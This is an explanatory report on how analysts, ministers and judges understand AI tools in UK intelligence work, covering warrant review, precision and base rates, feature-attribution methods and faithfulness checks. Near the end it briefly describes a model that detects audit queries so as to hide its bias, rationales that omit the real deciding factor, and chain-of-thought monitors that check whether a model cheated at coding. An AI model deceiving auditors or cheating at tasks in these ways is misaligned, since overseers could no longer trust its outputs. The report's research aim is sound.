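# How people understand AI systems used in cyber security and national security

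## Who has to understand AI in security work, and why

Intelligence agencies, police forces and network defence teams use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort through more data than their staff could read. Most of the people who act on the results, sign off on them or check them afterwards are not AI specialists. An analyst may understand network intrusions well, and a judge may understand surveillance law, without knowing how the software reached its answer. Research on human understanding of AI in security work examines what these people need to understand, what they do understand, and which explanations or training help. It draws on interpretability (the study of how to make an AI system's internal workings and outputs understandable to people), the psychology of automation, and law. Law is relevant because statutes often give the final decision to someone who cannot examine the system.

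### A ranked list and a warrant

Suppose an agency holds records on 100,000 online accounts and wants to find those that a hostile state's hackers control. A program gives each account a score between 0 and 1 and lists the highest scores first. An analyst works down the list, picks one account, compares it with other records and drafts an application to intercept the messages of the person behind it. A senior official sends the application to a minister, who signs it. The papers then go to a judge, who must approve the interception before it can start. She has never seen the program and does not know what data its developers used. The only information about it in the file is that the account scored 0.93 on a tool that is "99 per cent accurate".

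The case is invented, but GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described a similar division of labour in *Pioneering a New National Security* in 2021. Its model for work on individuals is "augmented intelligence", in which software collates information and flags what looks significant, an analyst reviews it, and no action follows automatically. GCHQ acknowledged that cyber defence is harder to fit into this model, because a firewall often has to block an attack before anyone could confirm the decision.

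AI can now be used at other points in the chain besides the ranking. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) authorises and inspects the use of covert powers in the UK. Its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the AI tools it oversees, which are those that support applications for investigatory powers, help to carry out authorised activity, analyse the data obtained, or manage its retention, sharing and deletion. AI features in ordinary commercial software also count. So AI could have helped both to identify a suspect and to write the application that a judge reads about them.

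### The double lock

The judge is involved because of a safeguard that officials call the "double lock". IPCO's *Authorisations* explains that, for the most intrusive powers, a minister or chief officer first decides to issue a warrant. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, then reviews that decision, and the warrant goes ahead only with the judge's approval. In urgent cases, such as an immediate threat to life, the judge is told after the warrant is issued and may approve or quash it.

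Section 23 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 sets out the judge's task for interception warrants. She must review the minister's conclusions on whether the warrant is necessary on one of the permitted grounds and whether the conduct it would authorise is proportionate to its purpose. Proportionality means that the aim justifies the intrusion and that the intrusion goes no further than it needs to. She must also apply the principles that a court would apply on judicial review. A court ordinarily asks whether the decision-maker acted lawfully and reasonably, and does not take the decision afresh. If the minister misread an AI system's score of 0.93 as near-certainty, the judge starts from that misreading, and it remains uncorrected unless she asks about it.

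In 2024, according to IPCO, Judicial Commissioners sought clarification from outside the office in 93 cases and refused 13 applications across all powers. They refused one of the 3,059 targeted interception warrants they considered and eight of the 3,036 warrants for targeted equipment interference (hacking into devices). Figures this low could equally reflect careful applications or deferential review. The table of refusals does not separate out applications that relied on an AI output, so it cannot be used to judge how well commissioners handle them.

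### The Technology Advisory Panel

Judicial Commissioners have some technical help. Section 246 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who leads IPCO, to maintain a Technology Advisory Panel. The panel advises on how changing technology affects the use of investigatory powers, and on techniques for using those powers while interfering less with privacy. It must advise the Commissioner on any of these matters when he directs it to, and it may raise others with him or with ministers on its own initiative. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* extends "technology" to all relevant areas of science and mathematics.

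Under section 247 the Commissioner appoints as many members as he thinks the work needs, and members have the same powers to obtain information as a Judicial Commissioner. They have no power to decide anything. In the words of IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel*, the panel "is not a decision-making body", and its advice cannot constrain a judge's decision. (The Act also provides for a Technical Advisory Board, which is a separate body. The Home Secretary appoints its members, and they represent the companies that may receive notices under the Act and the agencies that apply for warrants.)

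The phrase "human understanding of artificial intelligence" comes from this panel. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*, a 2025 article on the panel, lists it among Daryl Burns's areas of expertise. Burns became head of cyber security research at GCHQ in 2009 and was later deputy chief scientific adviser for national security. The biography that IPCO published places him only in "a large UK Government department" and lists the subject among his current interests. He is no longer a member. On 1 January 2026 IPCO (2026) announced that he and Karen Danesi, another former GCHQ official, would leave during the year. The IPCO page now lists five members: Muffy Calder, a computing scientist, who chairs the panel; Alison Etheridge, a probabilist; Richard Mortier, a professor of computing; and John Davies and Duncan Attwell, who both come from security work in government and industry. None of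 their biographies uses the phrase, which described Burns's own interests and is not the name of an established discipline.

It is less clear how much the panel can help a judge with a particular case. IPCO contracts each member for 20 days a year, Computer Weekly reported. One member advised a Judicial Commissioner in 2019 before the approval of two notices that required telecommunications companies to retain internet records. But Calder told the magazine that it would be rare for the panel to get involved in specifics, and the magazine understood that the Commissioner had not consulted the panel before approving a contested order against Apple in January 2025. (IPCO would neither confirm nor deny that the order existed.) Most of the panel's work on AI is general, such as training judges and staff, writing an aid for assessing proportionality and joining inspections. The judge in the invented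 case would probably have to interpret the sentence about accuracy without the panel's help.

### What the score means

The program in the case is a classifier, a system that sorts things into categories. Its developers trained it on accounts that people had already labelled as hostile or harmless, and the software adjusted its internal numbers until its scores separated the two groups. The score measures how closely an account resembles the hostile examples. A person chooses a threshold, and the program flags every account that scores above it. GCHQ describes training data as "baked in" to the finished model, and warns that a model can be very hard to understand without knowing what data went into it.

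If 100 of the 100,000 accounts belong to the hackers, the base rate, which is the share of accounts that are hostile, is 0.1 per cent. At a threshold of 0.8, the program flags 90 of the 100 hostile accounts and misses 10, which are false negatives. It also flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 harmless accounts, which makes 999 false positives. The analyst's list therefore has 1,089 accounts. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are of interest, is 90 divided by 1,089, or about 8 per cent.

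In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of hostile cases that the program flags and *f* the share of harmless cases that it flags, then

precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, no matter how good the program is by ordinary standards.

| Accounts examined | Threshold | Hostile, flagged | Hostile, missed | Harmless, flagged | Precision |
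|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 0.80 | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| All 100,000 | 0.95 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 55% |
| 1,000 that contacted a known hostile server | 0.80 | 90 | 10 | 9 | 91% |

A higher threshold buys precision at the price of missing four times as many hackers. Running the same program on a narrower group, in which one account in ten is hostile, raises precision from 8 to 91 per cent with no change to the software at all. (This supposes that the error rates carry over to the smaller group. The agency would have to test that, since harmless accounts that contact a hostile server may be unusual in other ways.)

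The judge's papers correctly call the program "99 per cent accurate", since at the 0.8 threshold it sorts 98,991 of the 100,000 accounts correctly. But a program that flagged nobody would sort 99,900 correctly. A score of 0.93 means a 93 per cent chance that the account is hostile only if the program is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If its developers trained it on equal numbers of hostile and harmless accounts, its scores will be far too high in a population where one account in a thousand is hostile.

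The program still helps an analyst decide what to read next, because it cut 100,000 accounts to 1,089 and kept nine-tenths of the hackers. But a one-in-twelve chance that a listed account belongs to a hacker is very weak as the main ground for intercepting someone's messages. Whether the program is accurate enough depends on what happens to the people on the list.

People need to ask different questions about two other kinds of system, large language models and AI agents. Developers train a large language model on vast quantities of text to predict what comes next, and it then writes text in response to instructions. It might summarise the suspect's messages or draft the application. Its typical errors, such as an invented detail or a dropped caveat, are hard to count as false positives. An AI agent carries out a task through a series of its own actions, using tools such as a browser or a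 command line. Given the flagged account, an agent might query several databases, discard some of the results, follow a link to a second person and return a finished file. Anyone reviewing that file needs to know what steps the agent took and what it left out, as well as what it concluded.

### Four things to understand about a system

"Understanding the AI" can mean at least four things, and much confusion comes from running them together:

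- its purpose and data: what the agency uses the system for, what its developers trained it on, and whose data it now processes;
- its general behaviour and limits: how often it goes wrong, on what sorts of cases, and in what conditions it gets worse;
- the reason for one output: why this account scored 0.93 when a similar one scored 0.4;
- its internal mechanism: how the calculations inside the model turn an input into a score.

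A person can have any of these without the others. An engineer may be able to write out every operation in the network but not know how many harmless accounts it flags in this population, because only a test on labelled cases can measure that. An analyst may have learned from experience that the tool misfires on university networks but be unable to say why.

Usually, no one can fully understand how an AI system works. GCHQ called deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple connected units, effectively "black boxes". The largest have billions of these units, and it can be hard or impossible to tell how they produced a particular prediction. A legal scheme that required judges to understand how a system works would rule out most modern systems.

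To review necessity and proportionality under the double lock, the judge needs to know what the tool is for, whose data it processes, how many innocent people it flags for each real target, and whether a less intrusive method would do. The judge could not answer any of these questions from the values of the model's internal numbers, so the double lock does not require the judge to know them.

When the flag is the main evidence against one person, error rates alone are weak support, because they describe the whole list rather than that person in particular. The judge then needs either an explanation of why the tool flagged that person or evidence independent of the tool. Measured error rates also describe only past cases. GCHQ's paper notes that AI does poorly where the past is a bad guide to the future and that people can fool it, and hackers have every reason to change their habits once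 they suspect what gives them away. That is a good reason for someone technically qualified to look inside the system, but a much weaker reason for the judge to do so.

### Trust is a different thing

Security work requires appropriate reliance on AI, which means accepting an output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. General trust or distrust of a tool can't achieve this, because it leads a person to treat every output the same way. An analyst who has seen fifty correct flags in a row may trust the tool completely without knowing where it fails. This is how automation bias develops, the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence against it. A minister who distrusts all software knows no more than the analyst about where the tool fails.

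The same gap can exist between an overseer and an agency. Calder told Computer Weekly that the British arrangement works very well "because we work on trust", and that the panel has never used its legal powers to demand information. The same article reports that MI5, the domestic security service, knew as early as 2015 and 2016 of problems with how it held some of its data, but did not tell the Home Secretary or its overseers. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, found that MI5 had unlawfully held the private data of millions of people, and that successive home secretaries had kept signing warrants after clear indications of unlawfulness. In a separate case, IPCO said that MI5 had misled it into amending a draft report. Caroline Wilson Palow of the campaign group Privacy International, which helped to bring the data case, concluded that overseers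 must verify and not rely on trust alone.

Cooperation may well get more out of an agency than formal demands would. But the facts missing in the data case were about what data MI5 held and how it handled that data. They belong under purpose and data, the least technical of the four headings, so a judge would have lacked them even with a perfect understanding of neural networks.

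## Setting out what each person needs to understand

An agency can find many gaps in understanding before they do harm by writing down the questions each person in the chain must be able to answer. It lists the decisions each role makes, works out what information would change each decision, and turns that information into questions. A question belongs on the list if two plausible answers would lead the person to act differently. A judge would decide the same way whether a neural network had ten layers or a hundred, so the number of layers doesn't belong on the judge's list. The share of flagged accounts that prove hostile does, because 8 per cent and 91 per cent support very different applications.

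In the invented case, the leader of the team that works through the ranked list decides where to set the threshold. If each account takes 20 minutes to check, one analyst would need about ten weeks to check the 1,089 accounts flagged at 0.80. The 110 flagged at 0.95 would take a week, but the program misses four times as many hackers at that threshold. To choose, she needs to know the number of flags and misses at each threshold and how long a check takes, but knowing how the program calculates a score would not help her.

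### Asking analysts about their work

Outsiders find it harder to work out what would change an analyst's mind. One way to find out is cognitive task analysis, a family of interview techniques for drawing out the judgements behind skilled work. Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong used it with six experienced defence intelligence analysts in the UK for *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021). Each analyst described one memorable task from start to end, including what they did and considered. A researcher sorted their statements into stages, from the signal that starts a piece of analysis to the claim that ends it, and each analyst checked the resulting diagram of their task.

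The analysts described their jobs, not explanations of AI, so their needs have to be inferred. One searched reports for anything unusual, such as a new capability or activity in a new area. An analyst must know what ordinary accounts look like to do the same with a flagged account. Several analysts kept a trail back to their sources in case someone asked years later, "why did you say that?" They need reasons that they can record and still defend after the software has changed. Hepenstal and colleagues proposed, among other things, that a system that predicts events should show its caveats, its sources and what missing information could improve the prediction.

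Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes, and one researcher coded all the transcripts. Interviews with six people are enough to draw up a list of candidate questions, but far too few to show how common any need is. A memorable task may also be untypical.

The interviews also point to a weakness in listing only what people need to understand for today's decisions. In an earlier draft, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues considered software that extracts names and other details from reports so that analysts no longer have to read them. This would save time, but analysts learn what is normal by reading reports. Without that background, they would become worse at spotting what deserves investigation. The list therefore has to include what analysts need to keep learning, even if it doesn't affect their current decisions.

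*Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (Knack et al., 2022), from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), drew on consultation with stakeholders. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the report recommended tailoring explanations to each recipient's expertise, because data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies need different ones. It also recommended that analysts help to test prototypes.

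A person's expertise is a good guide to how to word an explanation for them, but a poorer one to what it should contain. For example, a judge and an inspector at the same oversight body may know equally little about software but need different facts, because the judge decides whether an interception may start and the inspector decides whether the agency has since kept to the rules.

### Explanation as an exchange

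*Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis* (Baber, McCormick and Apperly, 2021) considers what would count as a good answer to such questions. It was written for the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), which the UK security and intelligence agencies partly fund. Drawing on literature reviews and workshops, the paper treats explanation as an exchange in which an explainer and an "explainee" establish common ground. The two have to agree on which features of a case matter and why.

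CREST's summary of the report gives three levels of relevance. A cluster is a group of features that typically occur together, a belief is a reason why they do, and a policy justifies the belief and connects it to an action. Suppose the program finds a cluster in which the flagged account is active only at certain hours, hides its location and contacts a server that other hostile accounts have used. The analyst believes the hours match the working day at the hackers' office. The policy is that an account with this pattern justifies an application to intercept. A minister could accept the cluster and still reject the belief, because many harmless people keep the same hours.

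In *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI* (2022), Baber, McCormick and Apperly warned that the models machines create are more likely to rest on correlations, which people may mistake for causes. In the example, then, the analyst has to supply the belief and the policy, because a display of the features behind the score can't provide them.

The exchange must also allow disagreement. The explainer can point to features or give the rationale for choosing them. The recipient can dispute the features, or test the rationale with a rival account or a "what if" question. Baber and colleagues illustrated this with a training exercise in which reports variously described boxes as holding machine parts, electricals or white powder. An analyst who believes they all held white powder has to persuade a colleague that the other descriptions were misleading, or the colleague has little reason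 to ask for forensic reports on the boxes.

CREST drew five guidelines from the framework:

- include the relevant causes;
- include the features that matter to the situation and to both parties' goals;
- suit the recipient's existing understanding and what they want from the explanation;
- make the explanation interactive;
- where necessary, make it actionable, so that the recipient can use it to act or to do better in future.

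Interactivity is the hardest of these to achieve under the double lock, because Judicial Commissioners work from a file. They can ask for clarification, but that helps only if someone at the agency can answer. Baber and colleagues illustrated the framework with examples but did not test whether following it improves decisions.

### Seeing what a system is doing and knowing why

How much explanation a person can use depends partly on how much time they have. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research with military operations in mind, distinguishes display transparency, which gives a person a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, from explainability, which gives the logic or factors behind an output, usually after the event. The review predicts that people in fast-moving work will decide mainly from the display, and that explanations will chiefly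 improve their mental model (the working picture they use to predict what the system will do) for next time. A defender watching software block connections needs the display, while a judge reading a file has time for the explanation and little use for a live screen.

The National Academies also reported the view that people in demanding military settings are too overloaded to evaluate a system as they work. On this view, they should learn about it beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in reviews, instead of being given more information in real time.

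Mental models go out of date. Suppose an analyst has learned that the program is unreliable on university networks, so she discounts its flags there. If the developers then retrain it and fix the fault without anyone telling her, she will keep dismissing good leads. The committee noted that remote updates can change systems with little notice to the operator, and it called for research on quick ways to show how and when a system's behaviour has changed. The world can also change while the software stays the same. CREST's *AI and Senior Managers* (2021) warns that a model built on data from one time may not produce relevant outputs later. Everyone who relies on a system repeatedly should therefore be able to say what has changed since they last relied on it.

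### Questions for a tool that ranks leads

For the invented case, the procedure might produce the following table. Its entries are illustrative and do not come from any agency's guidance.

| Person | Decision | Questions the person must be able to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Whether to investigate a flagged account or drop it | Which features raised the score? Do harmless accounts share them? Did the program already use the records I am checking it against? What relevant data did it lack? |
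| Team leader | Where to set the threshold and how to divide the analysts' time | At each threshold, how many hostile accounts do we miss and how many harmless ones do we check? On what kinds of account does the program do badly? What did the last update change? |
| Minister | Whether the interception is necessary and proportionate | Of every 100 accounts with scores like this, how many prove hostile? What evidence is there apart from the score? Would a less intrusive method do? |
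| Judge | Whether to approve the minister's decision | Did the minister understand what the score means? Did the agency measure the error rates on accounts like these? Whose data does the program process? Would the case stand without the score? |
| Inspector | Whether the agency has used the tool as it said it would, and what it should correct | Are the version, data and threshold the ones it described? How often have flags proved wrong in use? Do the records show why the analyst chose this account? |

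An analyst can easily overlook the need to know which records the program used. If the program raised the score because the account contacted a hostile server, finding that contact in the logs does not corroborate the score, because the program has already used it. If the analyst reports it to the minister as independent support, she counts the same fact twice.

No one can answer the minister's first question unless analysts have recorded what happened to earlier flags, and the inspector depends on the same records. Van Gerwen et al. note that oversight bodies, such as the Dutch review committee for the intelligence services, may later use some of the intelligence that analysts gather to determine whether an intervention was proportionate. An inspector trying to measure the program's errors will need an analyst's note of why she dropped an account, even if the analyst has no use for it.

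A setting that suits one person can also mislead another. CREST's *A Sea Change for Intelligence Analysis* describes software that scores reports to help analysts decide which to read. Its designers biased it towards false positives so that analysts would be less likely to miss critical intelligence. That makes sense when a false positive means a few minutes of unnecessary reading. But a minister who took the same score as evidence against a person would be relying on a number its designers had deliberately pushed upwards. Anyone who uses a score for a new purpose needs to know which kind of error its designers preferred.

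The account's owner is not in the table because he makes none of these decisions. He has the most to lose if one is wrong, so the judge and the inspector have to ask about false positives partly on his behalf.

If a large language model summarises the suspect's messages, the analyst also needs to know which message supports each sentence of the summary. The 2021 interviews predate the wide use of such tools, but the worry about analysts who stop reading reports applies even more strongly to summaries. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (Ellison, 2026), an essay that was not peer reviewed, argues for training analysts in AI literacy. General training could teach an analyst to expect invented details, but only testing a particular model on intercepted messages can show how often it invents them there.

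### When developers choose what to show

Developers often begin with what they can easily show on a screen. They already have the score, the features that contributed to it and the accuracy figure from their own tests. They are much less likely to have the base rate in the agency's data, the results of earlier investigations or a comparison with less intrusive methods, because someone else would have to collect these. As a result, a judge's papers could include a phrase like "99 per cent accurate" without the share of flags that prove right.

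Baber and colleagues found the same weakness outside intelligence work. A display of alerts in financial trading showed the features behind each alert, but it gave the trader no way to question why those features mattered. A tool for deciding on loans did better, since it listed the rules that each application had met or breached and added a clear sentence of explanation. It was still not apparent whether a user could ask what would happen if the applicant changed something. In *AI and System Developers*, CREST makes a similar complaint about saliency maps, pictures that highlight parts of what a system is working on. Users find them intuitive, but they may not bring the users' understanding into line with how the system performs. (Methods of explanation are the subject of the next section.)

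Putting the right information on the screen may not be enough either. In an experiment that Baber and colleagues describe, participants chose how to control traffic joining a highway, gave their reasons and then compared their answers with a computer's, which were sometimes wrong. Participants often failed to notice that the computer's answer named a different ramp, or that it had misread a graph, although the ramp's name and the graph were both in front of them. Baber and colleagues think the problem is worst when a computer is right more than 80 per cent of the time but not always, because users then have to check its answers more closely than if it were poor or perfect.

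The remedy is to write the questions first and record beside each one who will answer it and from what data. Some questions will have no answer. If nobody can tell the minister how many accounts with similar scores turned out to be hostile, the agency should not yet offer the score as evidence, even if the tool is good enough for choosing what to read.

### Do people know what they need?

Interviews and consultations record what people say they need, which may not be what would improve their decisions. CREST's *Taking Decisions About Information Value* offers some evidence of this, reporting that analysts often depart from their colleagues' decisions, their own earlier decisions and training rules they claim to follow. Analysts who misdescribe how they decide will probably also misdescribe what would help them. Asking people which explanations they like is no more reliable, since the National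 Academies cite studies in which explanations increased trust even when they gave people no meaningful new information.

Cognitive task analysis partly answers the objection, because it starts from a decision someone actually made rather than a wish list. But it still relies on memory and self-description, whereas an experiment can measure the effect of information directly. The National Academies describe an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which people chose whether to use an automated agent's recommendations. Adding the agent's reasoning increased correct use by 11 per cent and correct rejection by 12 per cent. Adding information about uncertainty increased correct use by only 2 per cent more, but correct rejection by a further 14 per cent. On those figures, uncertainty information mainly helped people catch the agent's mistakes, which few people could report from introspection.

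Experiments like this are hard to run on real intelligence work. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023) describes how the UK's defence research laboratory tried to measure whether AI helped analysts, using the analysts' accuracy, speed, speech, heart rate and reported workload. The researchers found these measures less helpful than they had hoped. They rarely knew what would have happened if someone had made a different decision, and there might be too few military staff available for statistically significant results.

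It seems best to treat the questions from interviews as hypotheses about what people need to understand. An agency could test them by giving analysts old cases with known outcomes, supplying or withholding one piece of information at a time, and keeping on the analysts' list whatever improves their decisions. There are too few ministers and Judicial Commissioners to do much of this testing with them, but their lists can be based more on the law than on interviews, because the Investigatory Powers Act already states what they have to decide.

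## Choosing an explanation and checking that it is true

No single explanation answers both an analyst's questions and a minister's questions about an AI system, so an agency has to choose one that fits the question. It also has to check that the explanation is true of the system, because an explanation can include features that had little effect on the output. A person who cannot examine the system will not notice this error.

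### Six kinds of explanation

| Kind | How people or software produce it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Give each feature of the input a share of the score | What pushed this score up or down? |
| Counterfactual | Search for a small change to the input that reverses the output | What would have had to be different? |
| Similar past cases | Find the stored cases closest to this one and show how they turned out | What happened in cases like this? |
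| Simple rules | Fit a short set of rules to the complex model's own answers | How does the model usually decide? |
| General performance | Run the system on cases with known answers and count its errors | How often is it right? |
| Written rationale | Have a language model write out reasons | What would a readable argument for this output look like? |

A program might use two features to score each login to an agency's network for signs of an intruder, and flag any score above 0.5. Feature A is a login from a country new to that employee, and feature B is a login in the middle of her usual night. The program gives a login 0.05 with neither feature, 0.25 with A alone, 0.15 with B alone and 0.65 with both.

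One counterfactual for a login with both features is that the program would not have flagged it if it had come from the employee's home country, because the score would have been 0.15. Another is that the program would not have flagged it if it had happened in the daytime, because the score would have been 0.25. Both are true, and whoever designs the screen decides which one the analyst sees. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, built a version for security alerts with sliders that let analysts try out changes themselves.

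Past cases are easy to understand, but which ones the software finds depends on how it measures similarity. If it matches logins by country and hour while the model relies mainly on the type of device, the cases it finds are little help in understanding the model. Performance figures are the most direct answer to the minister's question about how many accounts with such scores prove hostile.

In *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*, Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) say that analysts want explanations for two jobs, confirming quickly that an alert is right and finding out how an intruder got in so that the team can block the same route. (Three of the five authors work for the security company CrowdStrike.) Feature attribution can help confirm an alert, but it is a poor guide to how the intruder got in.

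### Dividing up a score

A common rule for dividing a score among features is the Shapley value. It comes from game theory, where it is a fair way for players to split what they have earned together. For feature *i* out of *n* features, the share is

share of *i* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

Here *S* is a set of features that excludes *i*, |*S*| is its size, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only those features are present. The sum runs over every such set. The second bracket is how much the score rises when *i* is added to *S*. The first bracket weights that rise by the chance that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* when all the features are added one at a time in random order.

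With two features there are only two orders, so each gets a weight of one half:

- A receives ½(0.25 − 0.05) + ½(0.65 − 0.15) = 0.35
- B receives ½(0.15 − 0.05) + ½(0.65 − 0.25) = 0.25

The shares add up to 0.60, the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.65. A alone adds 0.20 and B alone adds 0.10, so the other 0.30 appears only when A and B occur together. The formula splits that 0.30 equally between them, so the shares don't show that half of the rise depends on the combination, which an analyst would want to know.

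The shares describe the program's score, not the cause of an attack. An employee on a trip to Tokyo who logs in when it is midnight at home gets a score of 0.65, with shares of 0.35 and 0.25. A spy who uses her stolen password from Tokyo at the same hour gets the same numbers. A fake email that captured the password may have caused the spy's break-in, but the email isn't one of the features. A different program could also give the same login different shares. If it gave 0.65 to logins with both features and 0.05 to all others, each feature would receive a share of 0.30.

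With 78 features there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sets, so software has to estimate the shares. SHAP, a popular tool for this, and LIME, a related method, switch features off at random, record how the model's score changes, and fit a simple weighted sum to the results. Gradient methods, unlike these two, need access to the inside of the model, because they calculate how sensitive the score is to a slight change in each input. Integrated gradients, one such method, adds up this sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one.

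These methods often disagree. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six of them on four systems: two that detect malicious Android apps, one that detects malicious PDF files and one that looks for flaws in source code. The methods differed considerably in which features they ranked highest, and on the source-code system each method produced a different top ten.

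### Three checks of faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the output. Security experts cannot judge it by whether an explanation sounds right, because knowing how attacks work doesn't tell them how the software produced its output.

The most common check removes the features listed in an explanation and measures how far the score falls. In the login example, removing A cuts the score from 0.65 to 0.15, while removing B cuts it only to 0.25, so an explanation that ranks A first passes. Warnecke and colleagues removed more and more of the top-ranked features and summarised how much of the original score remained. Integrated gradients did best, at 0.43, and SHAP did worst, at 0.82.

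*PROVEX* (2025) ran the check in both directions on an intrusion detector. Removing the parts of the input that the explanation listed lowered the model's probability by 0.82, and keeping only those parts left it within 0.15 of the original. An explanation that listed every feature would pass both tests, so length matters too. For one malicious Android app, Warnecke and colleagues found that one method marked 14 instructions as clearly relevant and another marked 2,048, far too many for an analyst to go through.

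A variant in *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) replaces random groups of features with neutral values and measures the correlation between each group's shares and the change in the output. A high correlation means features with large shares matter more to the model, and a negative one means they matter less.

Removing features from an input can create one that could never occur, such as a connection whose average packet is larger than its largest packet. A model's response to impossible traffic may reveal little about how it treats real traffic. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues proved that if an explanation method relies on impossible inputs, it can give different explanations for two models that agree on every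 possible input. When they reran LIME with its altered inputs repaired to obey network protocols, its faithfulness correlation changed sign in five of twelve comparisons.

SHAP had the highest correlation for neural networks in these tests, with or without the repairs, although it had come last in the 2019 study. The two studies used different data, different models and different ways of removing a feature. No single method seems to be best for security work in general, so an agency needs to run the checks on its own system.

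The next check is to explain the same input several times. When Warnecke and colleagues did this, the top features from LIME overlapped by 35 per cent on average and those from SHAP by 28 per cent, because both methods randomly choose which features to switch off. Gradient methods have no random step and gave identical results. A stricter check changes the input slightly, for instance by moving the login ten minutes later. If the explanation changes but the score hardly does, the analyst should not base a case on that explanation.

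Consistent results don't prove that an explanation is faithful to the model, since a method can repeat the same mistake. In six of the comparisons by El-Mahmoud and colleagues, ordinary LIME produced the same top features on every run. In the version that kept to the protocol rules, the average overlap was only 0.575.

The third check uses a case whose answer the tester already knows. A developer could write a login program that looks only at the country and see whether an explanation gives any weight to the hour. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did something close to this when they altered known features in traffic records and looked for them in the explanations. LIME ranked an altered feature first in 6.4 per cent of cases, and in 15.2 per cent when its inputs had to obey the protocol rules. (A miss is not always an error, because the model may not have used the altered feature.)

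A dishonest supplier could defeat some of these methods. LIME and SHAP query a model with inputs that differ from real data, and Warnecke and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and others that exploits this. The attackers add a second model that detects these queries and returns unbiased answers, which hides the first model's bias. An inspector who can only query a product from outside has to use methods like these, so an agency has good reason to insist on access to the model's internals when it signs the contract.

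### Models that learned the wrong thing

Even imperfect explanations have helped reveal models that relied on accidental patterns in their training data. Warnecke and colleagues found that features unrelated to security strongly influenced the output of all four of their systems. The PDF detector used the number of US letter-sized boxes in a document. It also relied heavily on JavaScript, which appeared in 88 per cent of the malicious files and about 6 per cent of the harmless ones. JavaScript is a more sensible clue, but an attacker could get round it by not using JavaScript.

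In *AI/ML for Network Security* (2022), Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues examined a published neural network that could tell traffic on a virtual private network (VPN, an encrypted connection) from other traffic almost perfectly. They fitted a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, to the neural network's answers. A tree with three questions reproduced all its decisions. Each question concerned a single byte near the start of a record, and none of those bytes had anything to do with VPNs. Most of the VPN records lacked a header that the other records had, so the same position held different information in the two groups.

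Jacobs and colleagues then altered those three bytes in the VPN records so that the tree's rules would misclassify every record. The network's accuracy did not change, because it could use other shortcuts. Its accuracy fell to little better than chance only when they altered the first 128 bytes. Although the tree had agreed with the network on every test case, it captured only part of what the network relied on.

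Jacobs and colleagues also tested a classifier that detected every Heartbleed attack in CIC-IDS-2017, a public collection of network traffic. Heartbleed makes a server leak the contents of its memory. In that collection, the attackers never closed their connections between messages. The researchers generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that did close them, and the classifier missed every one.

Researchers still use this collection, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues included it among the four they used. If a model has learned an accidental pattern in its data, a faithful explanation will show that pattern. A strange explanation may therefore be wrong, or it may accurately describe a bad model, and the removal check helps an analyst tell which.

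### A language model's written reasons

Written rationales are tempting to include in a judge's file because anyone can read them. In Rajhans's study, a language model wrote two or three sentences for each alert, following a template that put observation first, then reasoning, then conclusion. Because the template set the order, the order is not evidence that the system reached its recommendation by those steps.

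A language model predicts its reasons word by word, like the rest of its text. Developers also train it to write text that people rate highly and to reach correct answers. Neither goal requires the stated reasons to match the calculations that produced the answer. Suppose a model recommends intercepting an account's messages because the account hides its location. The owner's nationality, which was also in the file, may have been the deciding factor even though the text doesn't mention it. The judge would read a sound argument and have no sign that anything was missing.

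Reasons that a model gives only when asked after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. Many newer models write a chain of thought, a passage of working, before they answer, and this text can carry part of the calculation, as paper does in long division. If a model cannot do a task without writing, it leaves a written record of part of its working, but it may not leave one for an easier task. In mid-2025, Gizmodo reported on a paper in which several OpenAI researchers and their co-authors called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

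Guan and colleagues published tests in 2025 that measure how much a model's chain of thought reveals about what it did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. One model does a task, a second model (the monitor) answers a question about what the first one did, and the testers compare the monitor's answer with the truth. In some tests, they plant a hint and ask the monitor whether it influenced the first model's answer. In others, they ask which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether it cheated at a coding task. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions, and longer chains generally helped.

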